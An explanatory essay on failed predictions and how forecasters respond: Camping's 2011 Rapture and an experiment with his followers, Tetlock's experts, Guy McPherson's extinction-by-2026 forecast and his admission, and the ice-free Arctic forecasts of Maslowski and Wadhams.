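Researchers usually measure how strongly people believe in a prophecy by asking them, but believers may exaggerate in front of their friends. In 2011 four economists found a way to check. Harold Camping, the president of Family Radio, a Christian network with 164 stations and relays in the United States, had announced that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May. He said the saved would rise to heaven, and everyone else would suffer on earth until God destroyed the world on 21 October.

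Camping calculated the year from Noah's flood, which he dated to 4990 BC. In Genesis, God gives seven days' warning of the flood, and Camping read this as seven thousand years because a New Testament verse compares a day to a thousand years. Seven thousand years after 4990 BC is 2011, since there was no year zero. To find the day, he counted 722,500 days from the crucifixion, which he placed on 1 April in the year 33. He had already published a book offering September 1994 as a possible date, but this time he said there was no longer any question. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars on a campaign that included 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

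If Camping was right, money would be worthless after 21 May, so Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered his followers a choice between $5 now and a larger sum in four weeks (*The Economics of Faith*, 2012). They recruited people outside his Family Radio Bible study in Alameda, California, on 8 and 15 May. For comparison, they also recruited at a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon but refuse to name a day, a lesson their founders learned from the failed prediction of 1844. After exclusions, the sample was 23 Camping followers and 29 Adventists.

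Each person saw a picture of 50 balls marked with sums from $1 to $500 and circled every sum they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew a ball. If the person had circled the sum on it, they received a cheque for that amount, dated four weeks ahead. Otherwise, they received a $5 cheque they could cash immediately. Nobody could gain by misreporting their preferences, because the circles determined only whether a person accepted the sum drawn, not which sum was drawn.

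| | Family Radio followers | Seventh-day Adventists |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 23 | 29 |
| Median sum needed to give up $5 now | $500 | $7 |
| Average sum needed | $487 | about $20 |

All but one of the Family Radio followers turned down every later sum, up to the maximum of $500. The exception held out for $200. The economists counted a complete refusal as $500, so the true figures could be higher. To turn them into a degree of belief, let $v$ be the later sum that someone considers just as good as $5 now, $p$ the chance they give to the world carrying on as usual, and $\delta$ the value today of a dollar promised for next month. Then

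$$5 = \delta \, p \, v.$$

If the Adventists expected the world to carry on, their median of $7 gives $\delta = 5/7$, or about 0.71. With $v = 500$, this gives $p = 0.014$, so a typical follower of Camping was at least 98.6% sure that the world as they knew it was about to end.

The followers may have refused the money because doing so was a cheap way to show loyalty, a possibility the economists had partly anticipated. For some people the choice counted only if a coin landed heads four times in a row, a chance of about 6%, and for others it counted after a single toss. If the choice counted, someone who accepted every offer above $5 could expect about $79, so refusing every offer cost around $5 on average in the 6% group and $37 in the 50% group. The followers refused just as firmly at the higher cost, and they chose in private. But with 23 people the comparison could have missed a moderate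 difference, and $37 is still a small amount to give up out of loyalty to one's church. About half of the people approached in the two groups also declined to take part after reading the consent form. Some objected that the draw was too much like gambling or that it was work on the Sabbath, so the study may well have missed some of the strictest believers.

The Rapture did not come on 21 May. Augenblick and colleagues had promised their subjects anonymity and could not contact them again. Instead they analysed 1,538 messages posted on an online forum of believers in the month before the date and the month after. Camping had said that the Rapture would begin at sunset in the first time zone to reach it, around New Zealand. Two hours after that sunset, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that the real deadline was midnight in Jerusalem. Forum members soon endorsed the idea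 in eight other posts. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that nobody had allowed for daylight saving time, which gave them another hour. Believers kept moving the date by a day or less at a time until 23 May, when Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had taken place on the 21st.

Camping still expected the end on 21 October, which had been the day of final destruction in his scheme from the start. But he changed the meaning of 21 May. He had predicted that it would bring great earthquakes and five months of horror, and he now said that the event had been invisible. This is the kind of reinterpretation Melton described. Camping's prediction of visible destruction in October remained, and it failed too.

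In March 2012 Camping published an open letter admitting that he had been wrong about the date. He called his attempt to set one sinful and conceded that his critics had been right to quote the verse saying that no man knows the day or the hour. He also said he had no new date and no interest in looking for one. He fully retracted his prediction, although he took comfort in how many people had heard about the Bible because of the campaign. Like Miller, he retracted only after his last date had passed.

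### What political experts say when they are wrong

Political experts have reputations to protect, though they rarely give up their jobs or savings for a forecast. Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, spent much of his career recording their predictions and checking them later. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 experts. According to Collins, the project ran for almost twenty years, and the experts' basic task was to rate three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings totalling 10. For example, they might rate the chances that a government would lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger at the next election.

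In part of the project, Tetlock also asked the experts in advance how confident they were in their own view of the forces at work in a country. He then asked how likely each outcome was if that view was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was correct. From these answers he could calculate how much an expert's confidence should rise or fall after each outcome. Once the outcome was known, he asked the experts again how confident they were and had them rate arguments about why the forecast had or had not come true.

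Experts whose forecasts had come true raised their confidence by roughly the amount their own figures implied, but those who had been wrong lowered theirs by much less than they should have. The experts who had been wrong were also much more inclined to accept arguments that their forecast had not really been refuted, and those who relied on these arguments most changed their minds least. Tetlock identified seven types of these arguments, which he called belief-system defences.

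The excuses that Balch and his colleagues collected in Montana make a loose but instructive comparison:

| Defence | What an expert might say | What the Montana sect said |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | "I assumed that sanctions would stay in place" | War cannot start until 144,000 people have joined |
| An outside shock intervened | "Nobody could have foreseen the assassination" | God granted a reprieve |
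| It almost happened | "The coup came very close to succeeding" | The Soviet Union launched an armed satellite at the predicted minute |
| Only the timing was off | "The country will still break up" | Noah also had to predict the flood more than once |
| Such things are unpredictable | "Politics is too chaotic for forecasts" | No man knows the day or the hour |
| It was the right mistake | "Underestimating the threat would have been worse" | Silence would have put the people's blood on our hands |
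| The unlikely outcome happened | "I gave it a 20% chance, and it came up" | Nothing similar, since the leaders gave no probabilities |

Tetlock's experts used the "almost" defence about some of the largest events they had tried to predict. Some had said in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would still be in power in 1993. After it fell, they could point to the hardliners' coup of August 1991, which might have succeeded with better planning. Others had expected Quebec to leave Canada. They could cite the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point, and add that Quebec would leave eventually.

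Tetlock accepted that any of these defences might be correct. The referendum was close, and unlikely outcomes do sometimes happen. His evidence of bias is that experts used the defences mainly when their own predictions had failed. If the coup of 1991 nearly saved the Soviet system, then the people who had predicted its fall were nearly wrong. They had as much reason as their rivals to revise their views, but they rarely brought up the near miss.

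The defences work best for loosely worded forecasts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) gives the example of a prediction that, all else being equal, a policy "might" lead to a particular outcome. All else is never equal outside a laboratory, and "might" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance. A claim that an event will still happen eventually has no deadline. Forecasters can limit these defences by stating in advance when, or under what conditions, the prediction will count as wrong.

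Tetlock borrowed an old distinction between hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ones. Foxes forecast more accurately, and when they were wrong, their revisions were closer to what their own estimates implied. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that in some of the exercises hedgehogs became more confident in a view that had just failed. Festinger expected something similar of disappointed believers, although these experts had not been waiting for a flood and had no group of fellow believers.

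Unless prompted, even the foxes seldom considered how likely an event would be if their whole picture of the situation was wrong. Many experts, hedgehogs more than foxes, also later recalled giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, so they didn't need to defend their forecasts.

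## Why did Guy McPherson predict human extinction by 2026, and what did he say when it did not come?

The ecologist Guy McPherson taught at the University of Arizona until 2009. He has since lectured around the world on what he calls near-term human extinction, the claim that climate change will end the human species within years. On 24 November 2016, he told a New Zealand breakfast show that he couldn't imagine there being a human on the planet in ten years. On 24 November 2026, he published a post admitting that his prediction of extinction was wrong, without mentioning the anniversary.

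### From peak oil to "ten years"

McPherson's first dated predictions were about peak oil, the point when world oil extraction reaches its maximum. In a 2007 talk to public-health students, he said the American economy would collapse within a decade and the world's cities would go permanently dark by 2012. In 2008 he predicted the end of civilisation by 2018. Resilience's *How to Lose Friends and Demoralize People* (2023) collects these forecasts. The podcast belongs to the Post Carbon Institute, an American group that shares his worries about oil and climate and published his writing until about 2011.

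In 2007 McPherson still expected some people to survive, though he said that within a century or two humanity would be down to a few thousand scavengers near the poles. KMO, a podcaster who first met him in his peak-oil days, told Radio Ecoshock (2014) that when peak oil did not bring down industrial civilisation, McPherson began to say climate change would.

McPherson remembers it differently in *Killing The Natives* (2024), where he says that editing a book about rainfall and ecosystems in 2002 had already convinced him that humans would be extinct by 2030. But in a book published in January 2005, he wrote that there was little doubt the species would survive, which he now calls a lapse into "hopium". The scavengers of 2007 don't fit with extinction by 2030 either, so he may be misremembering what he believed, as Tetlock's experts did.

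In 2012 McPherson predicted that warming would kill much of humanity by 2020 and, according to a later interviewer, that extinction was likely by 2030. By 2014 the date varied with the audience. Alex Smith, the host of Radio Ecoshock, reported it as 2030 in one place and "before the year 2040" in another. On a New Zealand tour around the same time, McPherson spoke of extinction within 40 years, according to the Pacific Media Centre. Late that year he told the journalist Dahr Jamail, in *Are Humans Going Extinct?*, that he found it hard to imagine humans surviving into the 2030s. He added that he tried not to focus on any particular date in his lectures.

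But in the breakfast-show interview, McPherson made a flat forecast, with no probability or condition attached. He published the full transcript in *Born in Captivity* (McPherson, 2016). When the host, Paul Henry, expressed disbelief at "ten years", McPherson corrected him, saying "We don't have ten years." He explained that people who hear a number assume life will go on as usual until the last moment. He agreed that he had allowed more time in 2014, and said the situation had become far worse since. He refused to give a best guess when Henry asked for one, so ten years was the longest he would allow.

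He also made predictions for nearer dates. In 2017 he said the planet would be 6 °C above its baseline by the middle of 2018 and would have no atmosphere by 2050. Newshub's *Scientists secretly believe we're all going to die soon* (2018) reported that he said in March 2018 that most people would be gone before 2026. That June he implied that industrial civilisation would collapse in September. Neither the heat nor the collapse came, but in July 2019 Newshub's *The retired professor who thinks we're all going to die* (2019) reported that his ten-year prediction was unchanged. In a 2021 video described in The Georgia Straight's *Climate Cassandra Guy McPherson makes a case*, he called 2030 too conservative. He defended 2026 as a conservative estimate in an interview that the Resilience hosts watched, citing two peer-reviewed papers he had published with co-authors.

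McPherson moved his predicted date for human extinction from the 2030s to 2026, whereas prophets who change their dates usually choose later ones. He said conditions had worsened, so he might call the change a revision, but the new date depended on unsound calculations.

### Counting feedbacks

McPherson's argument begins with self-reinforcing feedbacks, in which warming causes a change that causes more warming. When sea ice melts, for example, it uncovers dark water that absorbs more sunlight. His online list held ten of these feedbacks in February 2013 and forty by late 2014. The list was persuasive because it was long and drew largely on scientific journals. In *The climate debate*, a 2013 post on the blog of Robin Westenra, a follower of McPherson's work, the writer was "reluctantly" coming round to McPherson's view because the ten feedbacks came from peer-reviewed research.

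The number of feedbacks matters much less than their strength. Suppose something warms the planet by $\Delta T_0$, and the feedbacks together answer every degree of warming with a further $f$ degrees. The total is

$$\Delta T = \Delta T_0\,(1 + f + f^2 + \dots) = \frac{\Delta T_0}{1-f} \qquad (f<1).$$

If $f$ is 0.5, an initial warming of 1 °C grows to 2 °C and stops there. If $f$ is two-thirds, it grows to 3 °C. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, treats such a tripling as possible without runaway warming. Warming runs away only if $f$ reaches 1, and forty weak feedbacks may add up to much less than that.

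Michael Tobis, an atmosphere and ocean scientist, reviewed McPherson's list in 2014 and concluded that the feedbacks could not possibly cause extinction in the 2030s. He also objected that McPherson multiplied feedbacks that should be added. Smith wasn't sure, because one feedback can strengthen another, as when soot from Arctic fires darkens the snow on Greenland. Both have a point. Feedbacks of 0.3 and 0.2 acting separately would add 0.43 °C and 0.25 °C to an initial 1 °C, but acting together they add 1 °C. They strengthen each other, but the warming still stops because 0.3 and 0.2 sum to less than 1. Smith objected instead that McPherson ignored the feedbacks that slow warming. For instance, boreal forests that have burned are less likely to burn again for some decades.

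### Arctic ice and methane

The Arctic has warmed nearly four times as fast as the world over the last 40 years, according to *The Global Arctic* (2026), a joint statement by the science academies of the G7 countries (S7 Academies). McPherson's main fear is that this warming will release methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, from frozen deposits under the shallow Arctic seas. In 2014 he was already treating this release, known as the "clathrate gun", as triggered, and he scoffed at a critic who disagreed.

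RealClimate (2012), a blog run by climate scientists, put the carbon in Arctic methane hydrates at 1,200 billion tonnes, compared with perhaps 500 billion that people could still emit while keeping warming below 2 °C. But its contributors expected this carbon to matter mainly over the following centuries, even if it came out slowly or as carbon dioxide. In 2020, reviewers at Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, examined a newspaper report that methane had begun to escape from the seabed deposits and found that the observations were too limited to support it.

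Permafrost on land is a smaller but better-established source. A study quoted in February 2026 on Arctic News (2026), a blog that has long warned of near-term extinction, estimated that permafrost releases 63 billion tonnes of carbon for each degree of warming, or about four years of human emissions. RealClimate estimates that about 1,000 billion tonnes produce 2 °C of warming, so this release would add roughly 0.13 °C per degree. That would seriously hinder efforts to limit warming, but it falls far short of runaway warming.

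### The cooling that pollution provides

Factories and power stations also emit sulphate particles, which reflect sunlight and hide some of the warming from greenhouse gases. If industry stopped, the particles would wash out of the air within weeks and the hidden warming would begin to appear. Scientists accept this mechanism but dispute McPherson's estimate of its size. He told Jamail that losing 35 to 80% of the sulphates would add 1 °C within days or weeks. By 2016 he was using a figure of 2.5 °C.

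James Renwick, a New Zealand climate scientist who went to hear McPherson lecture that December, put the true figure for hidden warming at about 0.25 °C in *Guy McPherson and the end of humanity (not)*. His estimate now looks a little low, since the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) allowed for up to 0.8 °C. Even that is a third of what McPherson's prediction required, and the oceans would take years to warm in response.

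This step requires industrial civilisation to collapse first. McPherson's old peak-oil prediction therefore became a premise of the new argument, but collapse now added to the warming instead of limiting it. In 2014 a reader suggested that peak oil would save humanity from the worst of the warming. *The exact timing of near term human extinction are academic* (2014), on the blog Collapse of Industrial Civilization, cited the aerosols in response. If collapse itself heats the planet, running out of oil would not save humanity. McPherson's June 2018 forecast followed the same logic, with a collapse in September, an immediate jump of 1 °C and then the end of all complex life.

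### How a blog reached 18.44 °C

Renwick traced the ten-year claim to a post on Arctic News by its editor, who writes as "Sam Carana". Carana had added up possible sources of warming and arrived at roughly 10 °C within a decade. The starting point was February 2016, then the warmest month on record relative to normal, as though it were typical. Carana later enlarged the sum. In its updated form, Arctic News' *Will humans be extinct by 2026?* (2016) has these components:

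| Source of warming | °C by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rise from pre-industrial times to 2020 | 2.29 |
| Carbon dioxide, 2020–2026 | 0.50 |
| Methane, other greenhouse gases and further feedbacks | 0.35 |
| Loss of cooling from sulphates | 1.90 |
| Soot, smoke and other pollutants | 0.60 |
| Loss of Arctic snow and ice | 1.60 |
| Methane from the seabed | 1.10 |
| Extra water vapour | 2.10 |
| Loss of low clouds | 8.00 |
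| Total | 18.44 |

Actual warming in recent years has been about 1.3 °C, and the world is on course for 2 to 3 °C, according to a *Guardian* article that McPherson quoted in November 2026. He disputes the first figure and says the planet passed 2 °C in 2023. Even if he were right, the total would be about 16 °C too high.

Nearly half of the warming Carana predicted comes from the loss of clouds, which Carana expected to break up once greenhouse gases reached the equivalent of 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide is now at around 430, so by the blog's own threshold this warming could not have arrived by 2026. Renwick thought the 1.6 °C for lost snow and ice might be right for the Arctic but not for the whole globe. For methane from the seabed, Carana cited researchers who in 2008 considered a sudden release of 50 billion tonnes "highly possible" and calculated that it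 would cause 1.3 °C of warming by 2100. Carana judged this conservative and predicted 1.1 °C within the next few years.

The method was to take a high figure for each item and assume everything would happen at once. The planet has been warming by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade, but the 2016 version required about 7.5 °C in the next ten years, thirty times that rate. Renwick knew of nothing in the geological record to suggest this was possible.

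### From heat to extinction

McPherson (2013) claimed that people would die out at 4 °C of warming, citing a 2008 article in the *Guardian*. In 2014 he expected the world to reach that point around 2030. He argued that continental interiors warm at least twice as fast as the global average, so plants there would die, and people cannot live without plants. In 2018 he named starvation as a main cause of death, as civilisation collapsed and farmers could no longer grow grain at scale. He added that unattended nuclear reactors might then melt down, though he said he was not predicting it.

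Much of this describes a real danger. Scientists quoted in the 2026 *Guardian* article expect that at 3 to 4 °C of warming, the economy and society would no longer function as they do now. Renwick wrote that another decade of business as usual could threaten hundreds of millions to billions of lives. Neither outcome is extinction, and in Newshub's *Humans 'don't have 10 years' left thanks to climate change* (2016), Renwick said that humans would certainly not all die off in ten years, or even in a thousand. Cribb's *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (2026) summarises a darker view from a *Lancet* commission that year, which found that nuclear war or malicious AI could wipe out humanity before 2100 and that climate breakdown is a real extinction risk in the centuries after that.

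McPherson also points out that other species are already dying out. The University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups* describes a study by biologists at his former university, who found no evidence that climate change had increased extinctions over the past 200 years. One of them, John Wiens, warned that past extinctions are a poor guide to the present threat.

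McPherson relies largely on analogy to argue that the ruin of civilisation would leave no survivors. He cites the San Benedicto rock wren, a bird that vanished when the volcano it lived on erupted. Wrens can fly and we can't, he argues, so it would be arrogant to think we could survive where the wren did not. The Resilience hosts objected that the wren lived on one small island, while eight billion people live all over the planet.

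### What his critics told him in 2014

Scott Johnson, a hydrogeologist and science writer, published *How Guy McPherson gets it wrong* in February 2014, more than two years before the ten-year claim. He argued that McPherson leaned on blogs and news stories, and that when he did cite journal articles, he often took a piece that didn't support his conclusion. Johnson compared him to climate sceptics, who reach the opposite conclusion in the same way. According to Eugene Weekly's *Radical Predictions* (2015), McPherson admitted to "cherry picking" his data but said that things looked worse whenever he checked the latest reports.

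Johnson and Smith also traced the date McPherson gave in 2014 largely to an Arctic News post by Malcolm Light, who calculated a mean extinction time of 2031.8 for the northern hemisphere and 2047.6 for the southern. Nobody seems to have peer-reviewed the post. McPherson's dates in the 2030s and his later date of 2026 both depended heavily on Arctic News, which is a blog.

One of the disputes is less one-sided. McPherson said on Radio Ecoshock that Paul Beckwith, a climate researcher at the University of Ottawa, predicted a rise of up to 16 °C within a couple of decades. Beckwith told Smith that this figure came from an ancient warming recorded in Greenland ice, and that he thought 5 or 6 °C in a decade or two was possible now. McPherson replied with links to videos that he said showed Beckwith talking about global temperatures. Johnson watched them and conceded that Beckwith was "either misspeaking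 or mistaken" when he called the Greenland figures global. McPherson probably hadn't made the claim up, but he had repeated something that a person trained in climate science should have recognised as wrong.

### The admission

In *Uninhabitable Earth Draws Near*, McPherson (2026) said he was pleasantly surprised that humans still existed. He wrote that he had "incorrectly predicted our extinction based on the work of other scholars", who had wrongly predicted the loss of human habitat. He added that displeased readers should silently curse him for quoting them.

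McPherson's admission of error is a retraction, which few forecasters make, but it is incomplete. He gave no year, did not mention the forecasts for 2018, and did not say which step of the argument had failed. William Miller and Harold Camping were more specific about their mistakes.

Blaming other scholars is one of the rationalisations that Dawson found among religious groups. Here the blame is partly fair, because Light and Carana did publish dates, and McPherson had always said he was only reporting other people's results. But most of the scientists on his list never predicted extinction. Beckwith, by McPherson's own account, thought people would survive a rise of 6 °C. In the 2016 interview McPherson complained that almost nobody else was willing to add up the feedbacks, and in 2018 he said that scientists who privately did not disagree with him were afraid to support him in public.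 He can hardly hold other scholars responsible now for a conclusion he had presented as one they would not state.

In the rest of the post, McPherson defends the original alarm. He discusses a 2026 paper warning that the climate may pass a point of no return, and says Earth is much closer to that point than the paper's authors or the press admit. He gives no new figures or year for human extinction, so he has neither revised nor redated the prediction, but he still makes it without a date. Camping said after his last failed prediction that he had been wrong to set dates at all, whereas McPherson says only that this prediction was wrong, and still writes of a future that may be "short".

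### Followers, and Arctic News

Some people made major changes to their lives because of McPherson's message. Johnson told Radio Ecoshock that he had emails from the spouses and relatives of people who had quit their jobs, left relationships or sold their possessions. These accounts are second-hand, and nobody knows how many such people there were. McPherson's blog had a notice at the top for readers who were thinking of suicide. By 2023, a Facebook support group for people who expected near-term extinction had several thousand members.

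Others were less committed to the date. The Collapse of Industrial Civilization blogger called the exact timing "academic" as early as May 2014. Westenra (2014), in *Serving empire of lies*, described giving up on preparations for economic collapse and coming to fear extinction within the next half-century, a much longer horizon than McPherson's. A sympathetic columnist in the NZ Herald thought the truth was "somewhere in the middle" and supposed that humanity had another 50 years. McPherson's advice to live fully, pursue excellence and love the people around you did not depend on the date being right.

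The best-documented departures came long before the deadline. The Post Carbon Institute stopped publishing McPherson around 2011, and KMO had decided by 2014 that he had gone too far. These were colleagues who disagreed with him, so their departures don't show what believers do when a prediction fails. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have counted the Facebook group's members before and after the date or surveyed them, so it is unknown whether they left, stayed or chose another year.

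The date given by Arctic News spread well beyond the blog, first through articles such as CounterPunch's *Looming climate catastrophe* (2017). Human Wrongs Watch's *Human extinction by 2026* (2019) described Sam Carana as a pseudonym for a group of climate scientists protecting their careers, a claim readers could not check. Carana worded predictions more cautiously than McPherson. The extinction page's title is a question, and the page describes temperatures that "could" occur. Other posts asked about doomsday by 2021 and a collapse of biodiversity in 2019.

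According to a note now at the top of the extinction page, Carana wrote most of the page in 2016, when the analysis concerned the "potential temperature in ten years time". Carana does not say there that this temperature was never reached. In February 2026 the blog carried the question "Will life soon disappear?", without giving a year. This comes close to quietly abandoning the prediction, though the old page is still online.

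McPherson's opponents remembered the date. The climate scientist Michael Mann called his kind of rhetoric "extremely destructive", and the Resilience hosts feared that people would hold his failures against climate science in general. Worrall (2026) did much as they had feared in *Oh No, We're All Dead*, an article on the climate-sceptic site Watts Up With That that asked whether failed climate prophecies were coming home to roost. He published it on 4 June, more than five months before McPherson's ten years were up.

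## Why did some scientists expect an ice-free Arctic by 2015?

The loss of Arctic sea ice was part of McPherson's argument, but the best-known failed predictions of when the ice would disappear came from two specialists. Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, said in 2007 that the Arctic Ocean could be free of summer ice by 2013. In 2012 Peter Wadhams, a professor of ocean physics at Cambridge, said the ice would all be gone by 2015.

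Arctic sea ice spreads every winter and shrinks to its smallest extent in mid-September. Satellites have tracked that minimum since 1979. Scientists usually call the Arctic "ice-free" when less than 1 million square kilometres remain, because some thick ice will probably survive north of Greenland after the rest has gone.

In September 2007, Arctic sea ice covered almost 40% less area than its 1979–2000 average. Climate models were on average about 30 years behind the observed decline, according to *The Future of Arctic Sea Ice* (Maslowski, Clement Kinney and colleagues, 2012). Forecasters had good reason to distrust the models, and some turned to simpler methods.

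### Maslowski's straight line

Maslowski looked at the volume of the ice instead of its extent. Nobody had measured its thickness across the whole Arctic for long enough, so he estimated it by running a computer model of the ice and ocean with records of past weather. In the model, volume hardly changed until the mid-1990s and then fell quickly.

He presented his forecast to the American Geophysical Union in December 2007. He argued that climate models underestimated the heat that ocean currents bring into the Arctic, as Satterfield (2007) reported in *New Study on Arctic Sea Ice*. But he did not get his date by simulating that heat. He took the volumes from his model and extended their recent decline in a straight line, according to the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2025), in *But you said the ice was going to disappear in 10 years!*

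The 2012 paper sets out a later version of the calculation. In the autumn of 2007 the Arctic held just under 9,000 cubic kilometres of ice, and since 1996 it had been losing about 1,120 a year. At that rate the ice would last another eight years or so, and the paper gives a date of 2016, plus or minus three years. It also lists the trend over other periods, from which anyone can work out other dates:

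| Period used for the straight line | Change in volume per year (km³) | When 9,000 km³ would run out |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1996 | +109 | Never |
| 1979–2004 | −343 | 2034 |
| 1996–2004 | −1,636 | 2013 |
| 1996–2007 | −1,120 | 2016 |

The last two rows match the two dates Maslowski gave in public. Both dates depend on starting the trend line in the mid-1990s, when the decline steepened. He had reason to start there because the difference between the trends before and after was statistically significant, but he could not be sure the steeper trend would last. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 2,353 for the rate of 1,120. If that is the uncertainty in the rate, the data could not rule out that the ice was growing, and a margin of three years was far too narrow. Maslowski and colleagues acknowledged the high uncertainty and offered 2016 as the early end of the range of forecasts.

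Maslowski had been less guarded with reporters. When BBC News covered his talk in *Arctic summers ice-free 'by 2013'*, he suggested that the ice might disappear even sooner, because the calculation left out the low ice of 2005 and 2007. In *New warning on Arctic sea ice melt*, BBC News later attributed the 2016 date to his new regional climate model, and quoted him as saying that in the past "we were just extrapolating". But according to *Could Arctic summers be sea ice-free in three years' time?* (Pidcock, 2013), he said in December 2013 that the 2016 date came from the old extrapolation and that his team had not yet used the new model to predict a date. The 2016 date was therefore mostly an update of the 2013 one, using newer data but the same straight-line extrapolation.

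### What Al Gore said

Al Gore, the former US vice-president, made the forecast famous. When he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in December 2007, a few days before Maslowski's talk, he said the summer ice could be gone in less than 22 years according to one study, and "in as little as 7 years" according to another by US Navy researchers.

Schmidt thinks the first study was a commentary in the journal *Eos*, which gave a guess of about 2030. The second was Maslowski's. Gore was reporting other people's estimates and said "could" both times, so the common claim that he predicted an ice-free Arctic by 2014 is wrong. Schmidt fairly calls the passage truthful reporting, but Gore left out the climate models, which gave much later dates, and he publicised Maslowski's number before other specialists had heard the talk. He kept citing that number until at least 2009.

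### Wadhams's curve

In 2009 Wadhams told the BBC that the summer ice would disappear within about 20 years, as quoted in Plus' *Ice-free Arctic within 20 years*. But by August 2012 he was saying that it would "be all gone by 2015", according to Carbon Brief's *Do we know when the Arctic will be sea ice free*. A month later he told the *Guardian* that he had been predicting the collapse for many years and had expected it in 2015–16.

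New monthly estimates of ice volume may explain the change. Researchers at the University of Washington began publishing them in March 2010, using PIOMAS, a computer model that they correct with satellite observations of the ice cover. By these estimates, September volume fell by 75% between 1979 and 2011. Wadhams and the Arctic Methane Emergency Group, campaigners who feared that an open ocean would release methane from the seabed, fitted an exponential curve to the estimates and extended it to zero.

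The choice of curve made a large difference. If the ice loses the same amount every year, a loss of 75% in 32 years leaves enough for another 11, until about 2022. An exponential curve assumes instead that the loss keeps accelerating. Suppose, for illustration, that the total loss doubles every ten years. Then the share of the ice lost by year $t$ is

$$L(t) = 0.75 \times 2^{(t-2011)/10},$$

which reaches 100% in 2015.

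The UK's Met Office doubted at the time that the Arctic had lost as much as 75% of its ice volume. But early results from a new satellite, CryoSat-2, suggested that the recent decline was at least as large as PIOMAS showed, according to evidence quoted in Arctic News' *UK Met Office keeps downplaying significance of events in the Arctic* (2012). Wadhams was probably right about how much ice had gone, but he wrongly assumed that the curve would continue.

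### Why volume seems to run out before area

Extrapolating the area of the ice gives a very different date from extrapolating its volume. Maslowski and colleagues report that September extent fell by about 16% between 1979 and 2002, while the modelled thickness fell by about 44%. Volume is area times thickness, so the fraction left in 2002 was roughly

$$0.84 \times 0.56 = 0.47,$$

a loss of 53%. Straight lines through these losses give three different dates for the end of the same ice:

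| Quantity | Loss, 1979–2002 | Year in which a straight line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | 16% | 2123 |
| Thickness | 44% | 2031 |
| Volume | 53% | 2022 |

The lines cannot all be right. The volume line reaches zero in 2022, but the extent line still shows 70% of the original ice cover that year, and ice that covers an area must have some volume.

Forecasters who relied on the trend in ice volume expected ice extent to start falling much faster. This was reasonable because a warm summer can melt thin ice over a huge area at once, and the record low of September 2012 seemed to support them. The other possibility was that the loss of volume would slow down.

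In an April 2012 article on RealClimate, three specialists, Schweiger, Lindsay and Bitz, explained that the ice loss would probably slow because of physical processes that an exponential curve leaves out. Schweiger and Lindsay belonged to the group that published the PIOMAS estimates. Ice insulates the sea from the freezing air above it, so the thinner it is, the more heat escapes and the faster it thickens in winter. Winds also pile up thick ice along the north coast of Greenland, where it is unusually persistent. In one set of climate-model experiments, researchers removed all the sea ice in a particular July, and within a few years the ice had returned close to its previous path.

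They also objected that some of the recent decline was probably due to chance. Arctic weather varies over decades, and a spell of unfavourable winds can produce what looks like an accelerating trend. Schweiger and colleagues tested this with several runs of a single climate model, which differed only in their natural variability. They fitted the same type of curve to each run for 1979–2011, and the curves gave very different dates for an ice-free Arctic. They concluded that natural variability might make prediction by extrapolation "hopeless", and preferred the climate models' range of 2040 to 2100.

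### What happened to the ice

The Arctic did not become ice-free in 2013 or 2015. The Met Office's *Arctic sea ice melt season 2016* (2016) reported that the ice extent in September 2016 was the third lowest on record, but very near the long-term linear trend. The last year within Maslowski's margin of error was 2019.

Arctic sea ice shrank to its 2026 minimum of 4.60 million square kilometres on 12 September. That tied with 2008, 2010 and 2025 for the tenth lowest minimum in the satellite record, and the 20 lowest minimums all occurred in the last 20 years, according to the National Snow and Ice Data Center's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026). Schmidt estimates that summer ice has declined by roughly 40%. According to Thoman's *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (2026), the typical minimum has fallen by 34% since the early 1980s.

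Thoman also finds no significant trend in the minimum since 2007, the year of Maslowski's talk and Gore's speech. He thinks this is partly because the ice farther south now melts away by early September. Most of what remains lies north of 76°N, where the season of strong sunshine is much shorter. Variations in the ocean and atmosphere also contribute. He does not suggest that the long decline is over.

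Wadhams kept setting new dates, and he also changed the definition of the event. In August 2016 he told the *Guardian* that the Arctic would be free of summer ice in 2017 or 2018, by which he now meant that the central basin would be ice-free and a ship could cross the North Pole. A month later he wrote of a largely ice-free Arctic "possibly as early as 2020". Fabius Maximus' *Terrifying predictions about the melting North Pole!*, a post on a blog critical of climate alarm, collects these statements. The central basin had still not become ice-free by September 2026, when a loose ice pack still reached the pole, according to the National Snow and Ice Data Center's *"Stranger Things" in the 2026 Arctic* (2026).

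Wadhams also said in 2016 that most people expected a record low that summer, but none of the 40 international groups that contributed to a joint forecast expected one (Climate Lab Book, 2016).

### Did other scientists object loudly enough?

Schmidt recalls that almost everyone in the field was unconvinced from 2007 onwards. At a Royal Society workshop in 2014, he asked Wadhams whether his extrapolation had any physical basis. Wadhams said it had none, but he remained confident that the summer of 2015 would be ice-free. Some scientists mocked the talk on Twitter, and Wadhams wrote letters of complaint, according to a reader's comment on Fabius Maximus.

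Some sceptics also bet money against the extreme forecasts, and Schmidt says they did quite well, though he doesn't name them or give the terms. A bet has an advantage over ordinary criticism because both sides must agree beforehand on what "ice-free" means and whose measurements will decide the result.

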